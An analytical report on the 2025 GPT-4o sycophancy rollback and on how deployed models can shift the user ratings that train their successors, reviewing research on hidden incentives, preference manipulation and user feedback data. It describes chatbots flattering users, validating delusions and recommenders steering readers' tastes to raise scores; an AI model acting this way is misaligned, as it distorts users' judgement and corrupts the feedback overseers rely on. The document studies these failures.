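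A bad result on a sycophancy test would not necessarily have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for deception that it did not normally use to block releases. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it would have weighed the score against evidence that users liked the model. Georgetown Law notes that the company has not disclosed what score a new version must reach or who approved this one.

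Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The cuts may have contributed to a sense of hurry, but they don't explain why there was no test for sycophancy. More time on the existing evaluations wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they didn't measure it.

### Why trial users liked a model that the public mocked

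The A/B result seems to conflict with the reaction a few days later. This may be because people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. OpenAI suggested something like this on 29 April, when it blamed its focus on short-term feedback.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Complaints began almost immediately, and by Sunday, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. The trial must have lasted at least a few days for staff to see that users were coming back daily, so many trial users probably had as long to tire of HH as the people who complained about it. But heavy users can fit a month of ordinary use into a weekend, so some complaints may still have come from people who had tired of it.

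Another possibility is that the trial users and the critics were different kinds of people. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, including people who want help with one email, while complaints on social media come from people who care enough to post. Chen said on the podcast that only a small fraction of "power users" had flagged the problem and that most people hadn't noticed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the OpenAI users who hated HH were its most vocal ones. If so, the trial may have measured average opinion correctly, and average opinion may never have turned against the model.

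The launch of GPT-5 in August gives this some support. Usage was growing, but many users protested that the new model was cold and asked for GPT-4o back. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in an interview with Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, that the company has to spend time where its power users are because the data may not adequately show how they feel. But the users who complained in August wanted more warmth, while those who complained in April had wanted less flattery, so listening to the loudest complaints is not a reliable way to detect sycophancy either.

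Chen had an interest in making the problem sound small, and OpenAI has published no figures to support his claim. Users who don't complain may also be the ones at greatest risk. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that after the update he received at least ten times as many emails a day containing "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness". This is only one person's experience, but people who think ChatGPT has helped them develop such a theory are unlikely to give it a thumbs-down.

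People may also have liked each reply but disliked the pattern. They enjoy being told that their idea is brilliant until they notice that ChatGPT says so about every idea. Goldman, the Fortune reporter, had begun to doubt the praise for much the same reason. Trial users see only their own conversations and usually don't know they have a different model. After the launch, people could compare screenshots, and they began to test the chatbot with deliberately terrible proposals.

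The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each explanation contributed. It counts somewhat against users slowly tiring of flattery as the main cause and somewhat in favour of a difference between average and vocal users, though much of that support comes from OpenAI executives. OpenAI could learn more from its records. If people tired of flattery, HH's approval rate should have fallen with each day of use. If the critics were unusual, heavy users should have rated HH lower than light users from the start. If the problem was the pattern across replies, people would have liked individual replies but rated the model poorly when asked about it as a whole.

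### Growth or usefulness

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company and began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it. The decision to launch HH can therefore look like OpenAI chose growth over its staff's judgement.

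One person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues at the Journal that training on user feedback had produced a "wow" bump in engagement, though the remark was about GPT-4o in general, not HH. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

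In its defence, OpenAI says people return to things that help them. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company looks at return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Turley argued on the podcast that OpenAI does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, since a better assistant finishes the job sooner. It values long-term retention instead, since someone still using the product three months later has presumably got something out of it. He told Heath that the business model gives OpenAI no particular reason to maximise time, because ChatGPT is free and people subscribe if they like it.

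Lambert also rejected the idea that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, though he said a surprising number of respected people in AI believed it. He blamed a training and measurement error. He had spoken to leading people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, and wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". But his evidence is about the people who train models, while the later reporting is about the people who decide which model to launch. Managers can pick the version that brings users back even if the team that trained it never considered retention.

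Turley's argument is reasonable for retention over three months, but OpenAI could hardly have measured that for HH. The March model had been the default for only four weeks when HH replaced it, so a trial comparing the two must have been shorter. HH's reported advantage was in *daily* returns. Turley told Heath in August that "very near-term, metrics-driven decisions" usually ruin a product, which is a fair criticism of the April launch.

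Even long-term retention would not show whether users benefit, because people return to a good doctor and also to a friend who always takes their side. To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would need to know what happened to users after they took the model's advice, or have independent experts judge the advice.

The two readings of the motive are compatible. Managers who believe that return visits show usefulness will choose the same model as managers who care only about growth. Nothing published shows what the people who approved HH were thinking. The pressure to grow continued. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

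## How a deployed model can change the ratings that train its successors

Users who enjoy flattery can push a chatbot towards it through their ratings, even if their tastes never change. But a flattering chatbot may also change the ratings. Some users who dislike flattery may stop rating replies, and others may come to expect praise. The company would then train its next model on different ratings than a more candid model would have received.

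### A system that changes its own data

Engineers usually assume that the data a learning system receives after release will resemble its training data. Distributional shift is a change that breaks this assumption, as when a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data is used in winter. The season causes that shift, but a system's own behaviour can also cause one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for this second kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

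Some of these changes are welcome. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so many of the crashes it predicts never happen. Krueger and colleagues were more worried about programs that recommend news. If engineers score such a program on how well it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it has learned what readers like, or because its recommendations have driven away the readers whose clicks were hardest to predict.

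The shift takes two forms. Let *x* be the system's input and *y* the response it has to predict. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the response to the same input, as happens if repeated exposure to a false story makes the same reader more inclined to believe it.

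For thumb ratings, *x* is the user, the conversation and the reply, and *y* is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Covariate shift changes who rates and what they rate, while concept shift changes how the same person would rate the same reply.

### Prompts, raters and tastes

Suppose that users fall into a few types, each with its own tastes. The approval rate for a kind of reply is then a sum over the types:

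approval = Σ (share of ratings from that type) × (chance that type approves)

A deployed model can change the mix of people who rate responses (rater selection) or how likely those people are to give a particular response a thumbs-up (taste change). It can also change the prompts people bring, which can affect ratings because the same person may want different things from a chatbot on different subjects.

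The subjects people ask about can affect overall approval rates even if everyone has the same tastes. Suppose that users approve of 30% of flattering replies and 70% of candid ones when they ask about work, but 80% and 60% when they ask about their personal lives. If 70% of the rated conversations concern work, users approve of 67% of candid replies and 45% of flattering ones. If only 30% concern work, they approve of 63% of candid replies and 65% of flattering ones. A reward model that reads the conversation can account for the subject, but anyone comparing only the overall approval rates would think that users had changed their minds about candour.

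Within a year, people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice much more often. OpenAI's explanation was that "AI and society have co-evolved", but it did not say whether GPT-4o's warmer manner had encouraged people to confide in the model. ChatGPT was also gaining users and features, so the increase alone doesn't show that the model caused it.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for more direct evidence that models change what people write. They analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and GPT models on a public website, measuring the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety bent downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. This timing is some evidence that the models contributed, because most other influences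 on users change gradually.

When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, however, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They called the evidence early-stage and said they weren't certain why the drops occurred. The study measured messages rather than ratings, so it supports only the first step, that a new model may change what people bring to it.

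A chatbot's past replies can also influence its successor when engineers use old conversations as training prompts. Nie and colleagues, who work on AI characters at Meta, tried to stop a model from overusing emojis by removing them from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If flattery spreads the same way, a model could pass it on through old conversations even if nobody had rated them.

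Nie and colleagues also compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live trial, active users engaged 10.6% more with the first model. The prompts had evidently changed enough between versions to affect training, though new features or new users may have caused some of that change.

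Reward models can also go out of date quickly. One that Meta trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 correctly predicted 61% of choices in the September batch of live chats, but only 50% to 51% in the next three batches, no better than chance. By then the annotators were judging different conversations and replies, and Meta had changed some of the questions it asked them. The team also suggested that live chats might be harder to predict. Because reward models can go out of date, a company needs fresh ratings, and collecting them gives each deployed model a chance to influence the next.

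### The same approval rates from different causes

In an invented example, 1,000 users each rate one flattering reply and one candid reply. A group of 800 users approves of 40% of the flattering replies and 60% of the candid ones. The other 200 users approve of 90% of the flattering replies and 30% of the candid ones. The overall approval rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% for flattering replies and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% for candid ones.

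The company then releases a flattering model, and one of several things happens.

| What happens | Raters with the first group's taste | Raters with the second group's taste | Approval of flattery | Approval of candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 800 | 200 | 50% | 54% |
| Half of the first group stop rating | 400 | 200 | 56.7% | 50% |
| 200 of the first group adopt the second group's taste | 600 | 400 | 60% | 48% |
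| 500 of the first group stop rating | 300 | 200 | 60% | 48% |

In the second row, flattery has gone from four points behind to almost seven points ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind. A reward model trained on these ratings would now favour flattery.

The last two rows have the same approval rate, although in one 200 people have come to like flattery, and in the other 500 people have stopped rating and everyone else's taste hasn't changed. The number of ratings differs, but that difference would disappear if the product had doubled its users in the meantime, with the same mix of tastes and departures. The company therefore can't tell from the totals whether it is seeing rater selection or taste change.

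To find out whether the release changed users' tastes, OpenAI would have to follow individual users. If the same people rated the same replies before and after the release, only a change in their tastes would alter their ratings.

The distinction affects what the company should do. If half of the first group have stopped rating, it can count each remaining member's ratings twice, which restores the original 54% to 50%. This works only if the members who stopped rating had the same tastes as those who continued. If 200 people have changed their tastes, there are no missing raters to make up for, and the company has to decide whether to trust the new tastes.

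That decision isn't purely technical. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, showed that two scenarios can have the same mathematical structure even though the influence seems manipulative in one and welcome in the other. A user who comes to prefer brief answers after months with a chatbot may have learned something useful, and one who can no longer bear criticism probably hasn't, but the ratings don't show which change has occurred.

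### Side effects and rewarded drift

A model can change its raters even if nothing in its training favoured that change. When engineers train a model on stored ratings, nothing the model writes during training can alter those ratings. Training therefore can't favour a reply for its later effect on raters, and any drift after release is a side effect. For instance, Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions to say goodbye too early, which could cut conversations short and so change which replies people rate.

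The drift becomes part of what the company rewards if it measures a model after the drift has begun. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, separates the two ways in which a deployed model can do well. Learning means performing well on the data as they stand, and steering means moving the data to where the model performs better. The review writes this in terms of error, but the same split works for approval:

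approval after release = approval from current raters + (approval from the new raters − approval from current raters)

For the flattering model in the second row of the table, this is 50% + 6.7% = 56.7%. Before release, it would score lower than a candid model with 54% approval. After release, it would score higher than the candid model's old score, even though its replies had not improved.

Whether a company rewards this kind of steering depends on how it measures approval. When half of the first group stop rating, the flattering model's approval rate rises, but its number of thumbs-up falls from 500 to 340. A company that counted thumbs-up would therefore see the loss of critics as a failure. If 200 people instead adopt the second group's taste, the approval rate rises and the count also rises, from 500 to 600, so both measures reward the change.

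The same problem can arise with other measures of use. Nie and colleagues define "engagement depth" as average use among people who used the product at all during the trial. A chatbot that drove away its lightest users would raise this average even if nobody else used it more. Meta also tracks "engagement breadth", the average share of days on which people in the trial were active, which falls when people leave. Using both measures makes it harder for a model to look successful by losing users.

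### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning method would exploit such opportunities. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would tend to teach that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not. A system *pursues* an incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present for years without any effect, until engineers change the training method and reveal it.

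The researchers built two simple tests. In the first, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each of which averages zero, and its score depends on the squared error. The intended solution is to guess zero for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so the program can predict it perfectly. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in every round. Over many rounds, the trick still lowers the total error if the other number's variance is normally more than 0.25.

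The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages zero. The researchers set the agent to consider only the current reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperating would mean accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later. A chatbot would be making a similar trade if it lost a few points of approval today but ended up with raters who were easier to please.

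With ordinary training, the programs almost never pursued the incentive. The researchers also tested training with an outer loop, a second process that compares whole programs and decides which to keep. They used population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs in large populations often began to accept a lower score now for a higher one later, particularly when the outer loop compared them frequently.

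No learner had to plan this. In a large population, a few learners will happen to make the sacrifice, and some of them will already benefit from the better conditions it created by the time the outer loop compares scores. The outer loop copies them because their scores are high, without any information about how they achieved those scores. The researchers had changed only how they selected learners, not how they scored the task.

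The failure also occurred without an outer loop selecting among learners. When the researchers used only Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated when earlier cooperation had already created good conditions, and this made cooperation look better than it was. The failures occurred only under particular starting conditions that the researchers chose, but they show that even a method meant to be short-sighted can give an action credit for conditions that earlier actions produced.

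Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner takes its place, so the first learner gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of ordinary training in both tests. It worked less well with only ten learners and the shortest interval between comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

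### A simulated news site

The next simulation was somewhat more realistic, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more loyal to the site when it showed them articles they liked, and every article at the top of the page increased their interest in its subject. The simulation included both forms of shift by design, to test whether an outer loop that selected recommenders for accuracy would increase them.

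Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated the site. The outer loop increased the drift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests a system has to be fairly good at its task before selection can act on its influence on users.

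Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift here. The researchers thought it unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the site soon had different readers, and a recommender that suited one copy might not suit another. Real groups of users also differ, so this failure is more relevant to chatbots than the success in the simpler tests.

The simulation shows only what can happen under its own rules, and Krueger and colleagues called it an extremely crude representation of reality. Their results depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than readers' interests. Nobody knows whether chatbot users behave like the simulated readers.

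### Whether choosing releases is an outer loop

Companies also compare whole models and keep the most successful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI chose HH partly because people came back to it more often each day. Treating this choice as an outer loop is an interpretation. OpenAI has not described its releases this way, and nobody has tested the idea on ChatGPT.

A thumb rating usually follows a reply within moments, but a return visit happens hours or days later, when the reply has had time to affect the user. If a model makes people more dependent on its approval, and dependent people return more often, choosing releases by return visits will favour that model. This could happen even if engineers never used return visits as a training reward. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the choice of release could reveal an incentive that training had hidden.

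But the selection is much weaker than in the experiments, where learners failed most often when the population was large and the outer loop compared them frequently. OpenAI had only a handful of finalists for the April update and had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. So few choices could not produce a complicated strategy for changing users, although a single choice is enough to favour a more flattering candidate.

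Random assignment also offers some of the protection that context swapping was meant to provide. Each version in an A/B test gets users from the same population, so a candidate gains no special advantage if its predecessor shaped those users. It can benefit only from changes it causes during the trial. Meta's trials lasted seven days, so a change in taste that took months would hardly affect their results.

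HH may also have won simply because people enjoyed it. OpenAI could have tested this by giving everyone the same model after the trial and asking them to rate the same replies. If former HH users had approved of flattery more than the others did, that would have shown that HH had changed their tastes. OpenAI has published no such comparison. The evidence so far suggests that choosing releases by return visits is at most a weak outer loop, and that the more plausible danger is a side effect that builds up over successive models.

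### How far ahead to look

OpenAI first responded to the episode by promising to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" in its use of feedback. This should help if people enjoy flattery briefly and then regret it. But Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing for longer-term outcomes can make some kinds of influence more rewarding.

In one of their examples, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first push towards conspiracy theories, which scores −100 points. That push changes him, so he enjoys every later one, and each scores +100. The total is zero after two steps but positive from the third onwards, so converting Bob looks like good service if the system is judged by his satisfaction over a long period.

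Krueger and colleagues argued that a truly short-sighted system has no incentive to shift its data, because the benefit always comes later. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon removes some incentives but point out that it leaves others. For example, clickbait attracts attention immediately and damages trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it.

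Users may grow tired of flattery, in which case their long-term satisfaction will fall and reveal the harm. But they may instead come to depend on it, and then training a model for long-term satisfaction will reinforce that dependence. A company therefore can't choose a safe period over which to measure satisfaction without knowing how its users' tastes will change.

### What could happen over many rounds

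*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens if a model and its users keep changing each other. In each round, the model produces several outputs, users pick the ones they prefer, and the company trains the next model on those picks. Users' tastes then shift partway towards what the new model mostly produces.

A simplified version with two kinds of reply, flattering and candid, shows the effect. Let *d* be how much users like flattery minus how much they like candour. Under one setting of the model, if users choose from a large set of replies, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by exp(*d*). Suppose *d* then moves halfway towards the share of flattering replies minus the share of candid ones.

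If the model starts with equal numbers of flattering and candid replies and *d* is 0.1, then after ten rounds 91% of its replies are flattering and *d* has risen to 0.71. If *d* starts at −0.1, 91% of the replies are candid instead. In both cases, the users' slight initial preference determines which kind of reply becomes more common, and that preference grows stronger over the ten rounds.

If half of each round's training data instead comes from a fixed set with equal numbers of flattering and candid replies, the model returns to an even split from either starting point. Wei and colleagues proved more generally that training only on users' picks can lead to many different final states, each with a single kind of output, but that a large enough share of fixed reference data leads to one final state from any starting point.

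The result depends on people coming to prefer what they see more often, which Wei and colleagues assumed rather than measured in ChatGPT users. If people instead tire of what they see most, flattery will become less popular as it spreads. OpenAI also trains on example responses and other rewards, not just users' choices, and these may limit how far the model drifts, much as reference data do. But existing models write some of the example responses, so the examples can change too.

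Repeated training can also make a company too confident about what users want. In a mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, an AI system learns people's beliefs about some fact and repeats them back, and people treat the answer as independent evidence. Each side then partly counts its own opinion again. Suppose the system gives each of *M* users' opinions a weight of *a*, and each user gives the system's opinion a weight of *b*. If *M* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a false belief. With 100 users, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. Tastes are not beliefs about a fact, but a company could make a similar mistake if its chatbot helped increase users' approval of flattery and the company took that increase as new evidence of what users had always wanted.

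Collecting new ratings may not correct the problem. Carroll and colleagues note that once a model has changed someone's preferences, retraining the reward model may only capture the new ones, because the person sincerely holds them. In the hypothetical case of Bob, he would ask for more conspiracy theories once converted. There is related evidence from real conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations with Claude that could distort their judgement, and *Who's in Charge?* warns that training on such feedback could create bad incentives.

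### Which parts of the loop April 2025 documents

In a complete feedback loop, a deployed model influences its users, their ratings shape a reward, and developers use that reward to train the next model they deploy. Meta has documented most of such a loop. Nie and colleagues describe how the team used conversations with each new character model to train the next, over eight versions after the public launch. Thumbs-up reactions played only a small part in that process, and the team did not measure whether the models had changed users' tastes.

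For GPT-4o, the public evidence covers some links and not others.

| Link | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Ratings of earlier ChatGPT replies became a reward for the April update | OpenAI confirmed this, but gave no dates or model versions |
| The reward made the update more flattering | OpenAI believes it probably contributed |
| Ratings of the update influenced the decision to launch it | OpenAI included thumb ratings in its trial and launched the update because of users' positive signals |
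| Users' reactions after the launch influenced its withdrawal | OpenAI monitored user feedback before the rollback |
| The update changed who rated, what they asked or what they liked | None |
| Ratings of the update helped to train a later model | None |

Users' reactions affected which model OpenAI deployed, but the known effects came through decisions by its staff. After the launch, those reactions helped OpenAI correct the model's sycophancy. A feedback loop is safer when people can ask what a rating means before acting on it than when ratings are turned directly into rewards, although OpenAI's staff had misread the ratings from the trial.

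The April update is unlikely to have changed the ratings that trained later models, because it was live for only a few days, which left little time for people's habits or tastes to change. If OpenAI later trained on 90 days of ratings, five days with the update would have supplied about 6% of them, unless people rated it much more often than usual. The share would be lower still because not everyone had the update for all five days.

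The March version of GPT-4o, which was already sycophantic, had far more opportunity than the April version to change users' ratings, because it was the default for weeks before the April rollout and again after the rollback. Even if ratings of its replies went into the reward used to train the April version, that would not show that it had changed who gave ratings or what they liked. The same people might have given the same ratings to any model that flattered them.

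OpenAI could investigate this if it kept the date of each rating, the model version and an anonymous user ID. It could then check whether people who had used the March version for weeks rated similar replies differently from before, or whether different people were rating.

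## Evidence that ratings and raters change over time

The best public evidence on how thumb ratings change over time is *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's January 2026 study of Claude, which covers more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The conversations that people rated changed considerably over that year, but the researchers could not establish why. Other researchers have measured how satisfied people are with ChatGPT, or had volunteers use a chatbot for weeks and recorded how their opinions of it changed.

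### A year of rated Claude conversations

The Anthropic team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Beliefs are at risk when Claude confirms a user's suspicion that strangers are following them. Value judgements are at risk when a user relies on Claude to decide whether they are a good person. Actions are at risk when a user sends a partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it. The team graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, while confirming a delusion was severe.

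These risks partly overlap with sycophancy. In a separate sample of conversations from December 2025, Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. But users can also let a chatbot make their decisions even if it never flatters them.

To protect privacy, the team used Claude models to grade the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. The comparison between months is more trustworthy than the exact percentages because the same models graded every month.

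The team used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than other conversations. The study is unusually relevant here because a company would also use rated conversations to train a reward model on thumb ratings.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs or actions also became more common in the summer, then less common towards the end of the year.

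Users gave a thumbs-up to all three kinds of risky conversation more often than to conversations in general. This held across topics, so it did not happen only because people who discuss certain topics, such as relationships, rate more generously.

Ratings differed more when there were signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but users who had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values gave far fewer. The second result is partly due to the grading method, since graders often identified these cases by the user's regret. Still, it suggests that thumb ratings can reflect harm that users notice before they rate.

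A user's rating of Claude covers a whole conversation, so someone who gave a thumbs-up to a risky conversation may have valued Claude's patience more than its conclusion. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The comparison also pools ratings from the whole period, so it can't show whether users came to like risky conversations more. It does show that these conversations became a larger share of those rated and that users tended to approve of them. If Anthropic had trained a reward model on these ratings alone, the later data would have contained more examples of risky behaviour that users had approved, even if no user's taste had changed.

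### Competing explanations for the rise

A change in topics explains at most part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the six riskiest topics. Those topics became more common among rated conversations, which could have contributed to the increase. In the December sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

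Signs that users were vulnerable, such as a crisis or isolation, also became more common. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more of the people leaving ratings may have been vulnerable. The researchers thought it unlikely that users' lives had steadily got worse over the year.

Better models could also have raised the risky share of rated conversations, by giving people fewer obvious mistakes to complain about. Suppose that users rate 2,000 conversations in a month. Claude made an obvious mistake in 1,000 of them, such as writing code that doesn't run, and 100 of the others were risky, so the risky share is 5%. If a new model halves the number of obvious mistakes and nothing else changes, users rate 1,500 conversations, and the risky share rises to 6.7%. The increase within topics doesn't rule out this explanation, because Claude can also make obvious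 mistakes within a single topic, such as relationship advice.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 may also have behaved differently from earlier models. The increase roughly coincided with their release, but it unfolded over several months. A change caused only by the models' behaviour should have appeared as soon as people switched to them. The researchers suggested that a release might also change who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how people behave, which could create a feedback loop. They thought the increase probably had several causes.

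They had examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not choose among these explanations. Following individual users would have helped, since the explanations predict different things about them.

| Explanation | What Anthropic would see if it followed users |
|---|---|
| Different people are rating | Each person's conversations stay much the same, but newer raters have riskier ones |
| Users trust Claude more | The same people confide more and delegate more the longer they use it |
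| New models behave differently | Risk rises when a person switches models, even if they ask for the same things |
| There are fewer plain failures to rate | Each person has as many risky conversations as before but gives fewer ratings for obvious mistakes |

The study also tested whether a preference model used to train assistants favoured the risky behaviour that users approved of. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw risky replies. They then collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from more replies did not make risky ones much more or less common. Users' approval had evidently not made this preference model strongly favour risky replies, but the model did not reliably reject them either.

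### Satisfaction with ChatGPT

The longest public record for ChatGPT comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, beginning in May 2024. To estimate satisfaction, they had a language model read the user's next message and label the exchange good, bad or unknown.

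Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and four times as common by July 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*. Excluding unknowns, the share of good exchanges rose from about 75% to 80%.

The researchers checked these labels against users' thumb ratings and found that the two were correlated. For example, messages that asked for information or advice scored higher than other messages on both measures, according to a passage from the paper quoted by National Review. But both measures record an immediate reaction, so agreement between them can't show that the advice was good.

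Human labels provided a much weaker check. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the paper's methods, points out that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations from a public dataset. On the quality of an exchange, human labellers barely agreed with one another. Their score on a measure called kappa was 0.13, where

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

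If labellers would agree on half the conversations by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed on about 57%. People apparently can't tell from a follow-up message whether a user was satisfied, so there was no reliable standard for testing the classifier. Random mistakes would tend to hide a trend rather than create one, but a change in how users write follow-ups could produce a false trend.

If the share of good exchanges really rose, changes in topic explain little of the rise. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* lists the ratio of good to bad exchanges by topic, from more than 7 for self-expression to 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. David Deming, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in the newsletter forklightning that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year. If those seven in every hundred messages moved from technical help, where 73% of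 exchanges were good, to topics where 80% were, the overall share would rise by half a percentage point. Multimedia requests became more common over the same year, which would have lowered the overall share.

A change in users is harder to rule out. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) reported that ChatGPT grew from 400 million weekly users in early 2025 to more than 700 million. The later figures therefore include many people who were not in the earlier ones, and some earlier users had left. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, found that those who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it. The correlation was 0.18 among 139 users, and with so few people the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.34. The researchers considered this consistent with survivorship bias, a form of rater selection in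 which dissatisfied people leave and average satisfaction rises among those who remain.

There is better evidence that people's requests change as they keep using ChatGPT. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, while work messages grew 3.4-fold. Deming reports that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. New users with different interests therefore can't account for most of the shift. Some of the shift may still reflect who stayed, since a group will send a larger share of personal messages if its office workers stop using ChatGPT. Even so, the finding makes it more plausible that people rating ChatGPT's replies in 2025 were rating different kinds of help than they had a year earlier.

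None of these figures is specific to April 2025. The two reported satisfaction ratios are for late 2024 and July 2025, so they would be the same whether approval had risen steadily or jumped in the spring. Even monthly figures would barely show the effect of the withdrawn update. If it had raised the share of good exchanges by five percentage points for five days, the average for a 30-day month would have risen by less than one point.

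The number of messages from established users changed little for months, then rose from April until June. Orland links this to the launch of two other models, o3 and o4-mini. The April update lasted only days, so it can't explain two months of growth. The March version of GPT-4o was the default for most of that time and could have contributed, but people may send more messages for many reasons besides enjoying the replies.

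### Trials that followed people for weeks

Randomised trials avoid much of this uncertainty, because the researchers decide who uses which chatbot and can question the same people repeatedly. In the most informative trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

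The researchers created these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. The vector gave them finer control than written instructions would have and made it harder for participants to change the chatbot's assigned manner through conversation.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions of the chatbot and asked them to chat with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed politics. Participants rated the chatbot after each conversation and answered questions each week about their attachment to it. About 89% completed the trial, so the dropout rate was lower than for an ordinary product.

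The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm versions |
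| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm versions |

Warmth lost much of its appeal within a month. The engagement rating of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over 19 sessions, while that of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly four points in total. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap came from people growing to like the cold versions.

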